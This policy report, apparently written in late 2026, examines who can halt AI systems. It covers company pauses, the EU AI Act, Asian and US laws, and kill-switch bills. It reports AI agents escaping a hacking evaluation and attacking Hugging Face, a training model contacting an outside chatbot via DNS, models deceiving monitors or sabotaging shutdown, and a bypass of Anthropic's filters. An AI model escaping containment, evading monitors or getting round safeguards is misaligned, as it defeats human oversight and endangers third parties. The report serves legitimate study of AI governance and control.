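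Anthropic also halted external hacking evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Perez does not link the two earlier interruptions, in February and April, to any trigger in Anthropic's policy. These cases suggest that the company's staff can stop training without a policy trigger, though outsiders can't tell who made the decision or how long it took.

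On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider calls this the company's second pause in three months and reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

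Stopping the affected run was consistent with the rule OpenAI had adopted in August. That rule covered only the activity that had raised the alert, so the wider pause went beyond it. Senior people still had to judge whether one configuration error meant that other runs were unsafe.

After the August pause, OpenAI's monitoring improved enough to detect the September incident in minutes, whereas warnings in May and June had gone without an effective response for weeks. But the company had restarted training with an opening to the internet still in place. It had made a similar mistake in July, when it resumed its hacking evaluations and agents escaped the next day. OpenAI seems to have been better at stopping its systems than at setting conditions for restarting them.

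OpenAI made a different kind of decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped plans for a public release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives Astra as an example of a model the company held back because more time was needed to meet its safety standards.

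OpenAI therefore had a standard in some form, but it has not published the level of reliability it required for release. The decision resembles those in the frameworks more than the other pauses do, because it kept a model from the public rather than withdrawing a service that customers already depended on.

All these decisions mainly delayed the companies' own work, so they are weak evidence about how quickly a developer would withdraw a popular model. Help Net Security nevertheless reports significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

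O'Brien and colleagues predicted this pressure, although here it did not prevent a pause. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. Anthropic says it decided this independently of any safety incidents, so the delay is not evidence that an incident triggered a rule.

### Permission to continue

OpenAI has since begun requiring advance approval for some research. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, OpenAI adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

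This changes what happens when people are unsure. Previously, a run continued unless someone found a good enough reason to stop it, and on 27 June the on-call staff did not find one, although agents had taken over a server. If a run needs an approved safety case, the researcher has to explain beforehand why it is safe, and evidence that contradicts the explanation can become a reason to stop. For example, if the case relies on the agents being unable to reach the internet, it no longer holds once one of them does.

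The benefit depends on who approves the case and how willing they are to refuse. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so some decisions could be made without either body examining them. It is also unclear whether the approver can withdraw permission alone during an incident or must first consult the people who want the run to finish.

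Safety cases can fail in the same way as Knight Capital's compliance review, which did not cover a malfunction in the router itself. OpenAI tries to test its assumptions by having teams of its strongest models attempt to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they should not have access to. These tests can disprove a claim that the system is secure, but a failed escape attempt does not prove that every later attempt will fail.

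Evidence may become less reliable as AI systems do more of the research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic warns that such systems might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while being able to deceive people and hide evidence, and it recommends very high standards of evidence in that situation. Perez objects that high standards are a poor safeguard against a system that can tamper with the evidence. This is a reason to let people pause a run when they can no longer trust its records, even if they have not found any harm.

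## Duties to report and powers to halt in laws now in force

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy but not a statute, so a duty to stop an AI system should be more dependable when it is set by law. But few laws written for AI contain such a duty. In the United States, the main AI laws require developers to report incidents to offices that have no power to halt anything.

### Seven instruments out of forty

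Perez surveyed forty "instruments" (statutes, regulations, international principles, technical standards and company policies) whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes and employment law, and laws that ban a particular kind of output, such as deepfakes. He does not claim that the survey is complete.

He then looked for binding requirements to stop a system. He counted a provision if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, required a private party to halt the system, or required the developer to build in a way to halt it. He did not count measures against a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

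Seven of the forty met this test: the European Union's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean framework acts, two Chinese regulations and a California law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act target the running system itself. The other four stop a service, a flow of content or one customer's use.

The proportion depends on how Perez counts the instruments. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with the same problem in much the same way. If they counted as one, seven of the 28 instruments, or a quarter, would have a binding stop.

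Perez's decision to exclude vehicle codes matters more, because older laws on cars, aircraft or medicines may let an official halt an AI system even where no AI law does. In Texas, for example, a state department must suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not safe to operate. California's regulators used a similar power against Pony.ai in 2021. Perez's finding is about laws written for AI, which many countries lack. He lists Australia, Britain, Canada and India among those without a binding AI statute in July 2026.

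### The European stop button

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that a human overseer, assigned by the deployer, can bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act does not define "safe state" or set the order in which parts of a system should stop. No public authority may press the button or order an overseer to press it.

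Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. This is close to a complete advance authorisation, because the law sets the trigger, the intervention and who must act.

Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions and knows most about the system, while the deployer has no independent way to find its hidden risks. The deployer's decision also covers only its own use, so if one employer suspends a faulty recruitment system, others can go on using it.

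Article 20 gives the provider a wider duty to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. However, the company best able to stop a system may not be its legal provider. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but it owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help, mainly so that the new provider can show that the system meets the rules.

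### What European regulators can order

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, can act under three articles. Under Article 79, if a system is risky and breaks the rules, the regulator must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the regulator must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

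Article 82 covers a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous, and obliges the regulator to require measures that remove the danger. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing safety mark or documents, and can also lead to a recall.

These powers come from product law, where a recall usually means getting goods back from shops and customers. The Act's definition of a recall also includes disabling a system that deployers are using. A regulator can therefore have a system halted, but only by ordering a company that controls it to do so.

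The Act's rules on cooperation mostly specify who must inform whom. After a recall order, nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped, and a company could overlook a running copy, as OpenAI did in July.

### Reports after two, ten or fifteen days

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the Act's reporting duty, but the deadlines do not fit that aim well.

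*Article 73*, in the European Commission's official text as amended to July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident. The provider must report no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

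The regulator has seven days after a report to take appropriate measures. If the company uses all 15 days it has to report and the regulator uses all seven, the regulator acts on day 22. If it then gives the company 15 working days to correct the fault, the system could still be running after day 40.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not answered within 24 hours. Operators of critical infrastructure may already have to report under other EU laws. In that case, the Commission's draft guidance would limit their Article 73 reports to violations of fundamental rights, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins.

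To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This should not delay an emergency stop, because switching a system off is not an investigation and the provider does not need the authorities' permission. But a company that retrains a faulty model to test a theory before informing the authorities could break the rule.

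### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

Much of this is not yet in effect. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to begin (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The postponement covers the stop button requirement, the deployer's duty to suspend and the provider's duty to correct or disable. An employer that discovers a dangerous fault in its recruitment software today therefore has no duty under Article 26(5) to stop using it.

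The reporting duty and the regulators' powers belong to a different chapter of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But Articles 73, 82 and 83 concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules begin. Article 79 covers AI systems more generally, and regulators may already be able to use it in some cases.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

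The European Commission's power over general-purpose models also dates from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. These are models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that other companies build into their own products. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate".

The article uses the word "request", but a company that refuses one can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

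Before the Commission makes a request under Article 93, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. This lets the Commission consider milder measures before it takes a widely used model off the market. But Article 93 has no emergency procedure and sets no deadline for the provider to comply, so it is better suited to a danger that lasts for weeks than to an attack in progress.

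The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models sets shorter reporting deadlines than the 15 days allowed for high-risk systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code with Chinese and American rules. Companies that sign the Code promise to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

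Under a measure that Perez quotes, signatories to the Code also promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model when its systemic risks are not acceptable. One named risk is that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. But the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, so a signatory that is too optimistic about its model could leave it on the market without breaking this promise. The Commission must consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which gives companies some reason to take them seriously.

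### Vietnam, Korea and China

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly, although the article doesn't specify a number of hours. A state agency can also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", even if the company has not failed in its duties.

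Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined. Its weakness is that no one can use it until an incident occurs. Article 35 lets the authorities act earlier, by having a system suspended or ended when they determine that it risks causing serious harm. But this power belongs to a transitional period for systems already running when the law took effect. The period lasts 12 months for most systems and 18 months, until September 2027, for those in healthcare, education and finance.

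Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a company that develops, uses or provides technology covered by the Act to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The power can be used before any harm occurs, and an official decides whether the danger exists.

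The same act does not require anyone to install a shutdown function, though the minister of science may recommend it. A company that never installed one might argue that it therefore had good cause not to activate one. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every agency head holds it and no particular agency is responsible for preparing to use it.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to manage risks and monitor safety accidents. After an investigation, the minister can order an operator to cease or correct a violation. Such an order may force a company to stop providing a system, but it requires a breach of the rules, so it would not help with a dangerous system whose operator had followed them. The act also funds research into how to implement the older act's emergency shutdown, which suggests that Korea has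 not yet settled on a method.

China's rules mainly control services and content. A generative AI provider that discovers illegal content must, under the Interim Measures of 2023, stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

Stricter rules took effect on 15 July 2026 for AI services that imitate human companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and must keep the relevant records. Regulators can order the service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. They can also impose a fine of up to 200,000 yuan when people's lives or health have been harmed. Perez found no other law in his survey with even this limited requirement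 to keep records during a stop.

China's emergency planning for AI is more detailed than these halting provisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for generative AI cover preparation, early warning, response and recovery. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The guidelines are advisory. Zhang and colleagues find that existing Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes.

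### American reports that go to offices without a stop

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Zhang and colleagues give its general reporting deadline as 72 hours, and Perez gives the same 24-hour limit for imminent danger. The reports will go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

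Both laws define a critical safety incident partly by what a model does. Both definitions cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

That exception could matter in a case like OpenAI's. Its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation designed to bring out hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. The exception's wording leaves room for a developer to argue that breaking out of a test is part of what a hacking test elicits, and for a regulator to answer that nobody designed the test to include an attack on another company.

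Neither state's law gives anyone the power to interrupt a model after a report, or specifies what the receiving office should do with the report. Perez cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena's warning that such reports may remain in state agencies with limited authority and too little expertise to respond.

SB 53 could still support a stop indirectly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a framework authorised the engineer on duty to end a dangerous run, a manager who prevented this might put the company in breach. But developers choose what to promise, and the main published frameworks contain little about models that are already running.

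The only American law among Perez's seven, California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), has a much narrower purpose. It has applied since August 2026. When a provider learns that a business customer has modified its system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours, and the customer must then stop using the system. California has no firm deadline for stopping a system that has escaped its developer's control.

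The thirteen laws on companion chatbots require operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires operators to end the conversation.

### Federal guidance without federal power

No federal AI law supplies the missing power. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the American firm Cravath, says an earlier version would have given the government 90 days to examine the most capable models before their wider release. The final order cut this to 30 days after industry objected. The section that creates the arrangement expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

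On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The Accord doesn't mention halting a system, though an outside auditor might notice that a company has no workable plan for stopping its models. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the companies can ignore it without legal consequences.

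The most relevant federal advice is MANAGE 2.4, an item in the AI Risk Management Framework that the standards institute NIST published in 2023. It recommends that organisations have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for using them. This is closer to an advance authorisation than the reporting laws of California and New York, because it links the means of stopping a system to people responsible for using them. But the guidance is voluntary, and organisations must decide for themselves how far a system may depart from its intended use before someone stops it.

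### An export rule used as a stop

The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows what officials may do when they want to stop an AI system and no law provides for it. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies, under a programme run with the government.

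Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic, from both models. It used an export-control directive, a tool for keeping sensitive technology from foreigners. The government has not published the directive or stated its exact legal basis.

Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It withdrew both models from everyone that day, and it could act that quickly because it ran them itself.

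The dispute was about how dangerous the demonstrated bypass of the safeguards was. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and already known, and argued that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A known bypass can still be dangerous if more people are about to learn it, and officials may have had information they could not publish. If other models could do the same things, however, withdrawing these two would have prevented little harm. An independent body with access to both sides' evidence could have tested these claims, but no law required such a review.

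It is also unclear how the warning reached the people who acted on it. Slaughter and May mentions a report that Amazon raised concerns about Mythos with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. The firm raises the question of whether such decisions depend on personalities and a small number of officials. A company with the right contacts could reach officials quickly, while a researcher with better evidence might not know whom to call.

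The export rule was also poorly matched to the danger. If the bypass could help someone attack a computer network, an American could misuse it as easily as a foreigner, yet the order would have left American citizens with access. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. As a result, the stop was broader than the government had ordered and better matched to the danger the government described.

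On 26 June, the government let more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide on 1 July. By then, the government had validated Anthropic's new filter against the bypass. Some limits on Mythos 5 remained for organisations outside the United States.

Perez thinks current laws almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return. Restoring access to a limited group first let the government reduce the disruption from the stop before it was ready to lift it completely. But nobody had published in advance the conditions for restoring access, so customers could not tell whether they would wait two days or two months.

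At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Perez attributes the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements. So the government obtained a delay without a formal order, at least from a company that wanted to keep the government's cooperation. It may have less success with a company that has no such relationship or runs its models abroad.

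### Deadlines beside powers

The table lists the reporting duties beside the powers to halt. "No fixed time" means the law requires a report but gives no number of hours or days.

| Law | Report due | Who may halt | What they may halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027 or August 2028) | 2, 10 or 15 days | Overseer, deployer or provider; regulators by order to a company | The system, its use or its sale |
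| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for serious security breaches, under the voluntary Code | Commission, by a request backed by fines | The model's availability |
| Vietnam, AI law | No fixed time | Developer, provider or state agency | The system |
| Korea, older framework act | None in the shutdown article | Any head of a central agency, by a request the company must normally obey | The system |
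| Korea, AI framework act | None in the article on orders | Science minister, after an investigation | The operator's breach, which may mean the service |
| China, generative AI rules | No fixed time | Provider; regulators if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious | Illegal content; the service |
| China, companion AI rules | None in the halting articles | Provider; regulators if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious | The service |
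| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Nobody | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Nobody | Nothing |
| California, SB 942 | None in the licence rule | Provider, within 96 hours of learning of the change | One customer's use |

The most exact reporting deadlines and the strongest powers to halt are in different laws. Korea's older act lets an official intervene before harm occurs, but its shutdown article does not require anyone to report the danger to that official. California requires a report within a day when lives are at risk, but gives the recipient no new power over the model. A country that combined these two provisions would have a warning and someone entitled to act on it, but it would still need to require companies to build the means to stop their systems.

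### What a late report can still do

Some AI systems cause harm slowly enough that a report can help stop them even if it arrives weeks later. Suppose a faulty benefits system wrongly rejects the same number of people every day and would run for a year if nobody intervened. If the provider reports it on day 15 and a regulator has it switched off on day 22, the stop prevents about 94% of the wrongful rejections. A stop on day 22 would prevent none of the harm from an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about 46 hours.

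The deadlines in Article 73 also start when a company learns of the incident, not when the incident begins. If a law had given OpenAI five days from when it learned that the agents were its own, a report on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended, would have been on time. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because for most of those 12 days the company did not know it had anything to report.

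Article 73 applies only to serious incidents involving high-risk systems on the EU market, so it does not require reports of some useful warnings. OpenAI's research model was never on sale, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall outside the article. An alert like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed in June would probably fall outside it too, because serious harm had not yet occurred. The EU could require reports of near misses, but it would then need people who could identify the important ones.

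A late report can also protect people elsewhere. If one company's agents escape through a weakness in widely used software, a regulator can warn others who run the same software. National authorities in the EU must notify the Commission of serious incidents immediately, which could help spread such warnings. But neither the EU nor California nor New York keeps a public register of incidents. California exempts its reports from public-records requests and publishes only anonymous totals once a year. Secrecy is reasonable while a weakness can still be exploited, but it can leave other developers unaware of a danger they could have removed from their own systems.

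Reports required within 24 hours when lives are at risk can do more, even without a power to halt. If an AI system has made a chemical plant dangerous, the police can close the roads and move people away while the company tries to stop the system.

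## Proposed emergency powers over AI systems and the objections to them

Officials in other fields can already stop dangerous machines, and some can act much faster than others. Closing a dangerous US workplace is relatively slow because the Secretary of Labor has to go to court. The court can issue an order before hearing from the employer, but that order lasts at most five days.

The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its 60-day orders without going to court, but it must first try to confirm its information, and an order lapses unless the agency sues within the 60 days.

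The Federal Aviation Administration can issue emergency orders that take effect immediately. The agency used one to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash, on preliminary evidence that the two flights had followed similar paths. The order stayed in force for 20 months. Regulators in China and Europe had grounded the aircraft earlier, which suggests that even an agency with a strong emergency power may hesitate to use it.

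The aviation regulator also has to approve an airliner before it can enter service, an advantage that no American AI regulator has. The regulator therefore had information about the 737 MAX long before anyone proposed grounding it, although it had left much of the checking to Boeing.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would not have a shutdown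 button or access to the company's servers.

| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Which companies? | Those that operate such a system or build it into their own, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model's output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down |
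| Who may order this? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| When? | After determining that a "covered incident" has occurred |
| When must the company report? | Within 15 days of becoming aware of a covered incident |
| What happens to the evidence? | After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records |
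| Who checks the stop? | The company confirms it, and officials verify it by audit, inspection or similar means |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders |

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident. In the first, someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down. In the second, the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. In the third, it hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

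Only the second kind requires harm to have occurred. The Secretary could therefore act early against a model that deceives its monitors, but might have to wait until ten people had died if a model failed in a way that fitted none of the other three descriptions. Korea's older framework act is more flexible here, because officials can use it to prevent imminent harm.

The bill relies on the companies to address danger before an incident occurs. It tells the Secretary to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident. These include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary is free to omit these milder measures, although Anadolu describes some of them as requirements. Even if the Secretary included them, officials could not order a company to use them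 until an incident had occurred.

The reporting deadline is too long to suit the emergency power. The Secretary could issue an order within hours of learning about an incident, but the company could wait 15 days to report it. Until it did, officials would depend on victims, journalists or intelligence agencies for warning, as they would if the bill contained no reporting duty.

The bill's rules on verifying a shutdown are better, because officials would have to check it themselves. In July, OpenAI's staff found another running version of its research model six days after reporting that everything was off. But the bill forgives a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency might pay nothing if it repaired the mechanism in that time.

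A fine of $20 million a day is about 15 times what a company that only just meets the revenue test earns from the system each day, but a fifth of revenue for a company that earns $100 million a day. The larger company might lose more by obeying a full shutdown than by paying the fine. However, the Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce the law.

### Why the bill might not cover the attack that prompted it

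Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover that attack, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were being tested on their hacking skill.

The exclusion makes sense because developers try to make their models deceive monitors and resist shutdown, so that they can find these problems before release. Without the exclusion, every test that produced such behavior would be a covered incident, and a company could avoid a lot of paperwork by testing less.

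OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did in July was part of a structured test. The government could reply that the test legally ended when the agents broke into another company's servers, and that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which may not require a controlled environment.

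A second obstacle is that the bill covers companies that offer the technology to others, and OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage. If "such technology" in the bill means OpenAI's AI systems in general, the bill covers the company because of its public products. If it means each model separately, the bill does not cover the research model.

The second reading would also exempt new products. A model released in June has no revenue from the previous calendar year, so it would not meet the revenue test until the following January at the earliest. Claude Fable 5 was three days old when the government acted against it. The Secretary must update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and could settle the question then. Congress could settle it more securely by changing a few words to limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the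 test environment and to base the revenue test on all of a company's AI systems.

### Bills that leave the switch with the developer

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. By his description, anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the company, not the federal government, would decide when to use it.

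On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

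Kennedy's bill would ensure that a company can stop its model, which matters because OpenAI lacked some of the necessary tools in July. But it would not help if a company has the tools but does not want to use them. Even with a perfect off switch on 27 June, OpenAI's responders would probably have left the run going, because they saw no need to stop it.

California's legislature had passed a similar requirement two years earlier in SB 1047. Before training a model at a cost of more than $100 million, developers would have had to build in the ability to carry out a full shutdown. The bill would therefore have covered a model still in research, which H.R. 9917 may not. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run such a model, so that the developer was not the only company able to stop it.

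SB 1047 would have given no official the power to order a shutdown, but the state's attorney general could have gone to court to seek one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used for risky purposes, even though a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. H.R. 9917 uses a similar cost threshold and adds a revenue test, so his objection also applies to it. California's later law, SB 53, kept the duty to report incidents but not the shutdown requirement.

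### Proposals in Britain and California

An amendment proposed in Britain would let a minister order a shutdown. This would put one elected politician in charge, whereas Korea lets the head of any central agency act. Clear responsibility helps in an emergency because nobody has to work out whose decision it is. But if the model ran in another country's data centres, the minister would need the cooperation of the company or a foreign government.

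In November 2026 a report in California proposed emergency orders and deadlines of 48 and 24 hours for reporting incidents. If the 48-hour deadline replaced SB 53's general limit of 15 days, the state would learn of most incidents at least 13 days before the present deadline. Emergency orders would also let officials act on incident reports, which the present law does not.

Congress could prevent California from acting on the proposal. The original version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill on frontier AI oversight, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people more and override only the weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu also opposes treating federal standards as an upper limit.

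### Two proposals from researchers

Ortega (2025) proposes an incident regime for threats to national security, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to prepare a "national security case" about the threats the model might pose. After an incident, the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which would help change the developer's safety and security procedures.

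This would mainly give officials better information. They would already have a document describing the system when an alarm arrived, and they would get the alarm two weeks earlier than under H.R. 9917. But changing procedures takes time, so a government would need a separate power to halt an attack in progress.

The other research proposal is to use an automatic circuit breaker to stop accidents, but to have people with the necessary authority decide how far to escalate against an adversary. The distinction is sensible because an adversary, unlike an accident, can study an automatic trigger and exploit it. Someone who knows that a model shuts down after 1,000 suspicious requests can send 999 and keep using it, or send 1,000 to cut off everyone who uses the model.

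Responders may not know at first whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. Hugging Face spent days treating OpenAI's agents as an unknown attacker. In a sense the agents were both an accident and an adversary, because OpenAI did not intend the attack but the agents looked for ways around its restrictions. An automatic restriction could start in either case, and people could then decide whether to do more.

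### Where Congress stood in December 2026

By early October, H.R. 9917 had cosponsors from both parties, mostly Democrats, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it to pass before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027. If it didn't, someone would have to introduce it again.

The new Congress may be more receptive, though the states may act first. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders had not settled how to handle AI, and that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel because it might take over part of their work.

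Public alarm makes some action more likely. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. The poll is evidence that people support doing something, but not that they support any particular emergency power.

### Could a government abuse the power?

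An official who can switch off a company's main product has great influence over it, even without using the power. A government could threaten to shut down a model because its owner had criticised a policy or refused a contract. One commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* refers to an earlier federal action against an AI company that a judge found was probably illegal retaliation for protected speech.

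Supporters of a statute can reply that the government already has this influence. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order against Anthropic revealed an enormous power with no coherent rules on when to use it. H.R. 9917 would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred, a proportionate response, and a report to Congress. A company could also challenge an order in a federal appeals court.

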